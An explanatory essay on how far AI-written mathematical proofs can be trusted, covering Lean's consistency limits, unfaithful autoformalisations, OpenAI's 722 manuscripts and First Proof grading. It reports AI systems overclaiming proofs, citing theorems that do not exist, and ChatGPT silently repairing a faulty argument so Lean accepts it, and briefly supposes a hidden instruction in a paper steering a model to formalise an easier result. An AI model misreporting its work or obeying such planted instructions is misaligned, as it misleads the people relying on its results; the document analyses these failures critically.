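### Why Lean cannot prove its own axioms consistent

All these checks compare a proof with Lean's rules and axioms, so they could not reveal a contradiction in those rules and axioms. If there were one, Lean could prove every statement, and five correct kernels could accept both a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a proof that it is false.

A proof in Lean that Lean is consistent would not help show that it is. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean's logic, like Peano arithmetic, can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

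The theorem also limits what the formal proofs about con-leche and con-ron can establish. Mint presents them as addressing concerns about flaws in Lean's underlying logic. Proving that a kernel follows Lean's rules exactly doesn't require assuming much, but proving that it can never accept a contradiction requires assuming more than the logic it implements, and a sceptic can doubt the extra assumption.

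Logicians know roughly how strong that assumption has to be. They have shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the usual axioms of set theory remain consistent with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals added. These are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms cannot prove any exist. Set theorists have worked with much stronger assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction. This is good evidence but not a proof, like the checked cases of Goldbach's conjecture.

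Consistent axioms can still prove false statements about numbers, but for the Riemann hypothesis, consistency is enough to rule this out. The hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality that must hold for every positive whole number, so if it were false, Lean could refute it by a finite calculation, as with Goldbach's conjecture. If Lean accepts a proof of the hypothesis, then either the hypothesis is true or Lean's axioms contradict each other.

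### Whether computer proof is empirical

Philosophers were arguing about computer proofs long before Lean existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. Their program checked well over a thousand cases, too many for anyone to verify by hand.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem changed what counts as a proof. No mathematician had checked the whole argument by hand. People who accepted the theorem trusted that a machine had run correctly, and their evidence for this was observation, like a physicist's evidence from an experiment. On this view, knowledge of the theorem depends on experience and so is not a priori.

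Tyler Burge disagreed. He thought a computer could play the same role as the eyesight, memory and unchanging ink that someone relies on when reading a long proof on paper. These give the reader access to the argument, but they are not among the reasons for believing its conclusion.

Neither of them was writing about neural networks. Duede and Davey (2025), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, side with Burge on the four colour theorem and then ask whether the defence extends to AI systems. Their argument goes roughly like this:

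1. Appel and Haken could gain a priori knowledge from their program because it merely automated forms of reasoning that people already used.
2. Modern networks are opaque, so nobody can tell whether a network's output comes from reasoning of that sort. A good record supports the next answer only inductively, as past sunrises support the next one.
3. A proof checker does automate something people do, which is to check a proof line by line.
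4. Someone who attaches such a checker to a network can therefore gain a priori knowledge of what it proves, even though the network stays opaque.

The second step agrees with Tanswell and Berg's view that accepting a proof on a system's word never gives properly mathematical justification. The third is easier to dispute. No person could check 17 million lines, so the kernel automates human checking only in the sense that it takes a step a person could do once and repeats it an enormous number of times. People can read a kernel's source code, but the bug that Kumar used remained in that code until July 2026.

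People came to trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because dozens of computers produced the same file and several programs gave the same result. This also gives Tymoczko's side some support, because it is evidence from experience, like the evidence scientists get by repeating an experiment. Burge's defenders can answer that mathematicians also ask colleagues to reread handwritten proofs, and nobody concludes that those proofs are empirical. Rereading guards against slips, but the proof itself is still the reason to believe the theorem.

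Whether a proof gives a priori or empirical knowledge matters less for reliability than it might seem, because empirical knowledge can be very secure, sometimes more so than a priori knowledge. Hales's referees read a proof in the traditional way and were 99% sure of it, whereas Sutherland, who relied on software, put the chance of a problem at about zero.

### The theorem and the system that found it

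As with the verifier for greatest common divisors, if the checker never accepts a faulty proof, it does not matter how reliable whatever found the proof is. Real proof assistants nearly meet this condition, but not completely.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a checker wrongly accepts one in every million faulty proofs, and that a system makes a million attempts, of which 1,000 are valid. The checker accepts those 1,000 and, on average, about one faulty proof, so about 0.1% of the accepted theorems lack a valid proof. If only one attempt is valid, that share rises to about half. A poor system can therefore mislead people even if the checker is only slightly unsound, which is a good reason to run several kernels on a result that took a great many attempts.

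Checking proofs by computer does not show whether the claims a system makes without a proof are reliable. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces an example from November 2026. Asked about the chance of a proof of the hypothesis within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later acknowledged several mistakes, chiefly its failure to consider that someone might be asking because a proof already existed. One failed forecast does not show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with a probability of 0.05% occasionally happen. The forecast was also about people and machines, not a mathematical claim. Still, Lean's acceptance of 17 million lines that Claude helped to write was no reason to trust the 0.05% estimate.

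The same holds for claims much closer to the proof. Claude's English summary of its own argument may be wrong even though every line of the Lean code is right. Alpöge also expects the method to prove a still broader version, the extended Riemann hypothesis, given more time. The five statements that the kernels checked do not include that hypothesis, so this is a guess, though it may be an excellent one by the person best placed to make it.

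## Whether the checked statement is the intended one

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether the statement is faithful, meaning that it makes the same claim as the informal one. This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because its formal version was in Mathlib before the proof existed. Many other formal statements are newer, and AI systems now write some of them.

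### True theorems with the wrong meaning

The equation 1/x = 0 has no solution. If x is not 0, multiplying both sides by x gives 1 = 0, and if x is 0, the left-hand side is undefined. Yet Lean accepts this theorem:

```
theorem solvable : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

The first line states that there is a real number x for which 1/x = 0. The second line gives 0 as the example and tells Lean to simplify. Lean accepts the proof because its division has to return a value for every pair of numbers, and by convention anything divided by 0 is 0. To state the intended claim, the author has to add the condition that x is not 0, which makes the claim false.

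The convention does not make Lean inconsistent. The rule that (a/b) × b = a, for example, requires that b is not 0. But a reader may wrongly assume that a statement includes such a condition when the author has left it out.

Conditions can also be too broad or contradictory. If a formal version of Goldbach's conjecture covers every even number instead of only those above 2, an AI system can refute it at once, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. If a theorem's conditions contradict each other, nothing satisfies them, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion.

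Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example that is harder to spot. A simplified version defines n as the least whole number that is not the sum of two whole numbers, where 0 counts as a whole number. No such number exists, since every whole number is the sum of itself and 0. But Lean's function for the least member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean sets n to 0. If r is then defined as 1/(n + 1), Lean sets r to 1 and accepts that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, although r is undefined in the original text.

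Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program, even one that could solve the halting problem, can decide for every definition in a certain large family whether the number it describes exists. The theorem still allows a translator to settle particular cases and abstain from the rest. A translator could also add the number's existence as an explicit condition, though this would slightly change the author's claim.

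### How often AI translations are wrong

Autoformalisation is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean without proving them. If a translation compiled, two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each compared it with the original and marked it out of 10. It passed if both marks were at least 9.

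One system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search for existing Lean material and respond to Lean's error messages. It produced 198 translations that compiled (87%), but only 131 passed (58%). People then checked many of these verdicts:

| Translations by the agent | What people found |
|---|---|
| 70 that both judges accepted | 67 faithful, 3 wrong |
| All 67 that compiled but did not pass | 54 wrong, 13 faithful |

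If the error rate among the 70 holds for all 131 accepted translations, about 60 of the 198 that compiled, or 30%, did not match the original. Lean's error messages produced most of the agent's improvement in compiling, but nearly half of the extra translations that compiled did not pass. A system that keeps revising a statement until it compiles in Lean may change the claim.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did much better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations each produced in one attempt, compared with 21% of its own. It rejected 54 of their translations that compiled, but a further review found that only four of these were wrong. That review was not fully independent, because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewing models. It also covered only rejected translations, so it could not find errors that GPT-5.2 had missed.

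People also make many such mistakes. *ReForm* (2025) reports errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written formal statements in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet, which covers university mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also flagged 18 of their 227 textbook statements as missing context or false as written, and a faithful translation of a false statement is also false.

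Translating whole books is harder, because later statements depend on earlier definitions. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. Jack McCarthy could not find one accurate statement in a book for which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements. Brian Nugent found that the proved results in algebraic geometry were exactly those already in Mathlib. These comments concern particular books and do not give an error rate for all 26, but they suggest that Meta's checks for meaning, done mainly with other AI systems, missed errors.

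### How far automatic judges agree with experts

Zhang and colleagues also asked three people to assess 59 translations that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced for a random sample of the textbook statements. The automatic verdict matched the human majority in 54 cases (92%). Pairs of reviewers agreed in only 76% to 91% of cases, so some of the mismatches may reflect real doubt about what counts as faithful. In one case, the reviewers disagreed about whether a property counted as stated when it was part of an object's type in Lean but did not appear in the theorem itself.

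Other studies suggest that a judge's accuracy depends on what it judges. For *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Lean experts checked the translations by hand. The automatic judge accepted too many translations in one comparison and too few in another. When systems could make 128 attempts at each problem, the judge's ratings also showed almost twice as much improvement as the experts' ratings did. Part of this difference may arise because the experts examined only the first attempt that compiled.

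In *ReForm*, people judged 86.1% of one system's miniF2F translations correct, and the automatic judge's score was 87.7%. For ProofNet, the figures were 69.4% and 65.6%. The people and the judge may still have disagreed on individual translations, because wrongly accepted translations can offset wrongly rejected ones in the average.

A judge's rejections also become less informative as translators improve. The two newer models in Zhang and colleagues' study together made 454 translations. If every compiling translation that GPT-5.2 rejected were counted as an error, the error rate would be 12%, but the review confirmed four errors, less than 1% of the total.

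### An easier Erdős problem

A formal statement can match the published wording and still miss the problem mathematicians had in mind. In late 2025, Aristotle proved a Lean version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online collection. The problem starts with a set of whole-number bases d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 give 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with no power of any one base used twice.

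In the version that Aristotle solved, 1 counts as a power of every base, and a short argument settles the question:

1. List all the powers in increasing order, and let x be the next one on the list.
2. For each base d, the powers already listed are 1, d, d² and so on, stopping just before a power that is at least x. They add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
3. Over all the bases, the listed powers therefore add up to at least x − 1.
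4. If the listed powers can make every total up to S, then x is at most S + 1, so including x makes every total up to S + x. No gap ever appears.

The harder version excludes 1 and all other powers with exponents below a chosen value, and without 1 the argument fails at the start. It also requires that the bases have no common divisor above 1, since if all the bases were even, for example, no sum could be odd. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them, and without it the problem follows from a known result. Aristotle's proof was valid and helped to reveal the omission, but a headline saying that AI had solved the Erdős problem would have misled anyone who had the harder version in mind.

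### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion. Its paper and Lean proof both conclude that a smooth solution to these equations can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the Lean proof does not follow the paper. In one, the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker and cannot confirm the paper's bound. In the other, the Lean proof has a different bound on a term involving pressure and reaches it by a different argument.

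A much simpler experiment shows how such differences can arise. ChatGPT was asked for a Lean version of a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct roots. If a system only has to produce a proof that Lean accepts, repairing the argument without saying so counts as success.

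Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. That is plausible, but it would mean that Lean has not checked the proof in the paper.

Mehta writes in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that computer checks on AI results can go wrong, but gives no example. The Navier–Stokes paper is a documented case of how a check can mislead, since a reader could easily mistake Lean's verification of the theorem for verification of every lemma in the paper.

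### The Yang–Mills announcement

Experts disagreed about what a theorem on Yang–Mills theory would have to state. The theory underlies physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems asks for a proof that the quantum theory exists in a rigorous sense and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero (the mass gap). On October 26, 2026, OpenAI said that its models had proved the existence part. Peter Woit of Columbia University reports in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that OpenAI also announced existence proofs for quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks, and for "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics".

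OpenAI gave the material to five outside physicists. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they compared the roughly one million lines of Lean code with the problem and said on November 10 that they were satisfied. They published the code but not the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which they did not claim to fully understand.

Woit denies that this settles the existence part. A mathematician can try to construct such a theory as the limit of a sequence of approximations. A compactness argument shows that some of the approximations converge to a limit, but not that the limit is unique or behaves as Yang–Mills theory should. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten's official description of the problem excludes such a proof unless other techniques establish properties of the limit. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind.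 According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the accompanying paper notes that it proves neither the mass gap nor the uniqueness of the limit as space becomes infinitely large.

On the other side, Jaffe was one of the five reviewers, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone" in the article that Mint carried. That does not show that the proof meets the condition the two of them wrote. A commenter on Woit's post raised a deeper difficulty, which is that a complicated construction could turn out to be a theory in which particles never interact. The commenter knew of no standard list of checks for confirming that a construction is Yang–Mills theory. Without an agreed list, the Lean statement has no settled informal claim to match.

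Woit's objection to the rest of the announcement is stronger. The "completion" of the Standard Model was a theory with a larger symmetry, SU(5), and without the Higgs field that the Standard Model requires. A proof that this theory exists would not show that the Standard Model does. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls OpenAI's description fraudulent and the reviewers' assessments of the QCD and SU(5) material highly incomplete. Woit adds that in assessing the pure Yang–Mills material, the reviewers mainly checked that the Lean code agrees with the claims in ordinary language, which would not reveal an exaggeration in the press release.

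The reviewers released the remaining material in late November. They defended the delay, saying they had not asked for the claim and thought they had a responsibility to check it carefully before distributing it. One of Woit's readers replied that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so the delay only kept other people from challenging it.

### Ways to check a statement

The simplest precaution is to settle the formal statement before an AI system tries to prove it, as comparator's challenge files do. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) describes Elliot Glazer's proposal to create such a file for each open problem. Settling the statement first prevents the system from choosing an easier claim, but it doesn't help if the statement was already too easy, as with the Erdős problem.

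To know whether a theorem is true, a reader needs to check only its statement and the definitions the statement uses, not the lemmas in its proof. Those definitions cover little more than even numbers, primes and addition for Goldbach's conjecture, but for Yang–Mills theory they include a formal definition of a quantum field theory, which readers also have to judge. A reference library has no final theorem, so all of its definitions matter. The company Axiom Math announced in November 2026 that it had turned the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work, into about 16 million lines of Lean.

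Readers can test a definition on known cases. A definition of "prime" should include 97 and exclude 1 and 91. They can also ask for an example that satisfies all of a theorem's conditions, which shows that the conditions don't contradict each other, and try values, such as 0, where Lean's conventions matter. These tests catch many careless errors, but a definition that passes them could still differ from the intended one on an untested case.

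If two people or systems translate a claim separately, a program can look for a proof that each version implies the other. Any two theorems imply each other trivially, so Zhang and colleagues required each proof to use the statement it started from. They paired 40 expert-confirmed translations with other accepted translations of the same statements, and the program proved 113 of the 183 pairs equivalent. The other 70 may also be equivalent, because a limited search can miss a proof. Equivalent translations can also both be wrong if the translators made the same mistake, such as forgetting to exclude 0.

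A second system can translate the formal statement back into ordinary language for comparison with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that this translation may also be unfaithful. Even an accurate translation can hide a problem by leaving out a convention the statement relies on. The theorem at the start of this section translates literally as "there is a real number x such that 1/x = 0", which does not mention that Lean gives 1/0 a value. Asking the second system to list every such convention would be more useful.

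### Whether autoformalisation brings the trust problem back

Tanswell and Berg argue that autoformalisation cannot remove their doubts about language models, because Lean checks only a language model's translation of the proof. If Lean rejects the translation, the original proof may still be valid, since there are many ways to mistranslate it. If Lean accepts the translation, the model may have made the theorem trivial, added assumptions or made the argument circular. Someone who wanted undeserved credit could also hide an instruction in a paper telling the model to formalise an easier result.

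Having people write and check the formal statement in advance resolves much of this concern. It then does not matter whether the model translated the proof faithfully, as long as Lean accepts a proof of that exact statement. Lean can list any extra axioms a proof uses, and its kernel does not let a theorem use itself as a premise. A hidden instruction might change what the model writes, but it could not turn a proof of an easier result into a proof of the fixed statement.

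This defence applies to the theorem but not to the original proof. Tanswell and Berg discuss using autoformalisation in peer review, where the question is often whether the author's own argument works. The faulty factorisation shows that Lean's acceptance does not establish this. Their point about rejected proofs also holds, since a failed translation is weak evidence about the original.

Their other objection is that people would have to check the translations. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which a machine does the main work and a person watches for its mistakes. People do this badly, and do it worse as mistakes become rarer. The objection is weak when experts closely examine the short statement of a single theorem, because they do not have to search millions of lines for a rare mistake.

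The concern that a checked statement may not be the intended one has more force for large libraries. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of translated statements are wrong and that each of two readers independently misses a fifth of the errors. Both readers would then miss an error in about one statement in 2,500. In a library of 45,000 statements, the size of Meta's, about 18 errors would remain, and any of them could affect later theorems that depend on it. The real number could well be higher, because two readers who expect the same condition may both fail to notice that it is missing.

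## The record of AI-written proofs in research

Many AI-written proofs have no formal version, so mathematicians can judge them only by reading them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model that the public could not yet use, and more than half of their main results had no formal proof.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Infobae (2026) reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. They reportedly include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, which is a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis.

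OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying hypotheses. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the problems, but a second article by Infobae, which draws on *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

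Reports also differ on how much of the release Lean had checked. Infobae's second article cites OpenAI's repository, where about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Fakti.bg quotes a company representative saying that about 50% of the results were released without full verification. The first figure leaves about 58% without a Lean proof, so OpenAI may count some results as fully verified by other means, or the two figures may count different things.

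Lean coverage also seems to vary by field. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts close to his own specialty in number theory and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. Lean code may leave out part of an argument. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof about fluid flow that Alpöge posted in November with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but without releasing the numerical part.

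### Why three in 722 is not an error rate

Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is 0.4%, but this counts only the serious errors that someone found within a day. Suppose, hypothetically, that readers had examined a tenth of the manuscripts by then and caught half of the faulty ones among them. They would have found about one in 20 of all the faulty manuscripts, so three withdrawals would imply about 60 faulty manuscripts, or 8% of the total. Even that estimate would be very rough, because all three withdrawals came from one mistake.

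The rate also depends on what is counted. If the three manuscripts were among the 58% without a Lean proof, the rate for that group is about 0.7%. Adding the 14 revised manuscripts raises the overall rate to 2.4%, although one of the revisions only corrected a citation. Andrew Sutherland, who later helped check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious.

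An error in a proof does not show that its conclusion is false. The claim about zeros above 7/8 is true even if OpenAI's manuscript contains a mistake, because it follows from the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved six weeks later. A model's conclusions can therefore be more reliable than its proofs.

### The problems without a published answer

The published manuscripts reveal little about how the model behaved on the rest of the 4,000 problems. It may have admitted that it could not solve them, or it may have produced thousands of confident but false proofs. Here are two invented models:

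| | Cautious model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Problems it claims to have solved | 400 | 4,000 |
| Correct solutions | 360 | 360 |
| Share of its claims that are correct | 90% | 9% |

If a company published only the correct solutions, the two models would have the same public record, but someone who asked the second model a new question would have little reason to believe its answer. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Because some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed them itself. If so, the success rate would mean even less, since a model that chooses its own questions could pick ones it can answer.

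In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the questions at random. They sampled 200 recent mathematics papers, took one conjecture from each, and gave OpenAI's models up to three attempts at it, with a stronger model each time. The models claimed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, and used the option to answer "unresolved" for the other 75.

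A fresh copy of the model that wrote each solution then reviewed it, and 84% of the 125 solutions passed. This pass rate doesn't measure accuracy, because no expert checked the solutions and a model may miss its own characteristic mistakes. But the models rejected about one in six of their own solutions, which suggests that trusting a single answer is risky. Some of the counterexamples relied on careless wording. One was a graph with a single vertex, which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude.

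### Proofs that experts graded

Grades from human experts are more informative. Leading models failed the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad but earned near-perfect marks on the 2026 one. However, olympiad problems are short and designed to have neat solutions, so this success may not carry over to research.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses research problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published. In the first batch, in February 2026, publicly available models confidently gave proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI tried the same problems with an internal model, and its chief scientist said at least six of the proofs were probably correct. The estimate later fell to at least five, after a proof that OpenAI had been confident about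 turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The organisers had not planned formal grading, and Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* describes some of the solutions as "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

For the second batch, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and recruited 30 experts to grade the results (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Two or three referees assessed each solution without knowing which system had written it, and the editors used their reports to assign one of four verdicts. "Minor revisions" meant that an expert could fix any mathematical error so easily that the correction would not need review. Bad writing or missing citations could not lower a correct proof below that grade.

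| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

ProofCouncil, UCLA Moonshot and Momus are harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work. A technical fault left ProofCouncil with only nine results, and faults also affected Momus. In total, 17 of the 39 solutions (44%) received one of the top two grades. At least five of the 19 rejected solutions included an acknowledgment that the proof was incomplete.

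In October, thirty reviewers graded a third batch of ten problems, with human solutions of at most 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without a harness, solved seven. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. The system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, made major errors in everything it submitted. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the second and third batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

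The new scoring discouraged false confidence. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct, and a problem left blank scored 0. If a right proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a system should submit a proof only when it is more than 50% confident. Anthropic's system Siege left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. Its 60% success rate on the problems it attempted was lower than GPT-6 Astra's 70% on all ten, but five submissions are too few to show whether abstaining helped.

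Ten problems are also too few to estimate reliability precisely. For a score of nine out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. Every problem in these tests also had a fairly short solution that somebody already knew, whereas nobody knows whether an open problem has a short solution.

### Where the proofs went wrong

Abouzaid and colleagues found from the referees' reports that the systems often worked through the routine parts in great detail but treated the hardest step briefly, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the claimed result.

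One problem in the second batch shows how a system can be overconfident about an open question. Several coins each land heads independently with probability p, and each coin has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For which values of p does the total weight of the heads reach at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights? With three equal weights and p = 0.4, at least two coins must land heads for the total to reach 0.4. The probability of this is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so p = 0.4 is not one of these values.

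The mathematicians who contributed the problem suspected the inequality might hold for every p up to 1/3, but they had proved it only for p up to 10<sup>−46</sup>. They thought proving the full range might be about as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. Two systems offered proofs for every p up to 1/3. Both proofs relied on lemmas that do not appear to be in the papers they cited, and the referees found a counterexample to one of those lemmas. ProofCouncil passed with a proof that settled only certain values of p.

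On another problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed this error. In a proof about random processes, ChatGPT also cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, which means there may be exceptions of total probability zero. The proof depended on those exceptions, and the editors thought a non-expert would have struggled to find the mistake.

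### How well people and AI systems find errors

Referees do not always agree on how serious a gap is. One solution in the second batch relied on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

The verdict can also depend on the grading standard. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses one standard for olympiad solutions and another for research problems. Leaving out a difficult argument that the proof needs is a substantial error under the first, but a minor one under the second if the solution states the missing claim and outlines a plausible way to prove it. The same proofs can therefore have different error rates even when graders agree about the mathematics.

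AI graders can find real errors. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI proofs with human ones and reported 29 errors. Two of the study's authors reviewed them and confirmed 26 (90%). In the other three cases, the human proof covered a case the statement did not require, and the judge wrongly counted its absence from the AI proof as an error. These figures do not show how many errors the judge missed.

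*SnapJudge* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could distinguish 17 proofs in which reviewers had found a flaw from 13 that reviewers had described as correct. The model scored each proof by the severity of its faults. A flawed proof had a 0.81 probability of scoring worse than a correct one. A reader could use such scores to decide which manuscripts to examine first, but a good score would not justify accepting a proof.

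Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that when the mathematician Melissa Lee asked the same model about one of OpenAI's most prominent new results, it dismissed the result as a serious hallucination. A model may reject an argument only because it can't follow it, so this is weak evidence against the result.

### Whether machine proofs are harder to check

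A mathematician who looks for mistakes in a model's proof is part of what Tanswell and Berg call a reverse centaur. They worry that people become less alert as mistakes become rarer, and that a language model's proof is harder to check than a person's.

Tanswell and Berg's argument starts from how mathematicians read one another's work. Some studies suggest that referees often judge a proof's main idea and choice of tools instead of checking every line, although eye-tracking experiments suggest that they do read line by line. Referees can take this shortcut because human mistakes follow familiar patterns and competent authors rarely get the routine parts wrong. Tanswell and Berg think that a language model can make a mistake anywhere in a proof, so the reader has to check everything. The model's fluent, professional style also makes a proof look more trustworthy than it is.

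A precise citation usually indicates that an author has read the paper, but in the second batch such citations sometimes concealed a proof's main gap. One referee also found a correct proof hard to check line by line because its technical arguments were tangled and poorly motivated. Writing remained a weakness in the third batch, where a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

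Many of the errors described in the same reports were at the hardest step of the proof, where an expert would look first. This is evidence against the idea that errors could be anywhere, but the pattern could partly reflect how referees read, since those who concentrate on the hardest step may miss errors in the routine parts. Tanswell and Berg also note that checking is easier when the researcher already knows the answer, as in First Proof. To measure how many errors referees miss, researchers would need to plant known errors in some of the proofs.

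Referees may plausibly become less alert as AI systems improve, but the proofs they accept need not become less reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a system's proofs are wrong and referees catch 90% of the bad ones. About 9% of the proofs they accept are then wrong. If a better system gets only 1% of its proofs wrong and bored referees catch just half of those, about 0.5% of the accepted proofs are wrong. Tanswell and Berg could reply that a low error rate is still not properly mathematical justification.

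### Errors in human mathematics

Human proofs also contain mistakes. Tanswell and Berg's main example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof runs to thousands of pages written by many mathematicians, and even people who worked on it believe it contains many errors. They accept the theorem because they think the errors are fixable, meaning experts could easily correct them without substantial new mathematics.

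Errors also get into the best journals. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how people translated the main theorems of 50 papers from that journal into Lean and then had AI systems look for mistakes. In seven papers, the theorem was false as printed because an assumption was missing, though most of the missing assumptions were trivial. In 11 others, the mistake was in the Lean translation. Human reviewers had already checked both the papers and the translations and missed these errors.

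*To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI reviewer to check 2,500 published machine-learning papers and found an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, just over half of them mathematical. None of these figures is directly comparable with OpenAI's three withdrawals, because an audit that counts every missing assumption will find far more errors than the few serious enough to force a withdrawal.

It is fairer to compare the results by whether errors in the proofs could be fixed. First Proof's "minor revisions" grade is a very similar standard, and the 17 solutions with one of the top two grades meet it. OpenAI repaired or clarified most of the manuscripts in which it reported problems, and withdrew three. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, the AI system wrote new proofs for all 26 confirmed errors, and the new proofs had no errors. This shows that the system could prove the statements,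 but some of the new proofs may have used a different argument, so it doesn't show that the original arguments were fixable.

Established human results also have the advantage of years of use. A serious error in a well-known theorem would probably lead to a contradiction elsewhere or a puzzled question from someone trying to apply it, so mathematicians can reason that somebody would probably have noticed a fatal flaw in the classification by now. The same reasoning gives little support to a new manuscript, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

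The absence of reported errors gives even less support to a proof if nobody can follow the manuscript. According to Channel 24, a senior colleague of Lee's tried to read OpenAI's paper on a problem he had long found interesting. He found it so hard to understand that he would have rejected it immediately if he had been refereeing it for a journal. If other experts give up too, the lack of reported errors in that paper will be very weak evidence that the proof is correct.
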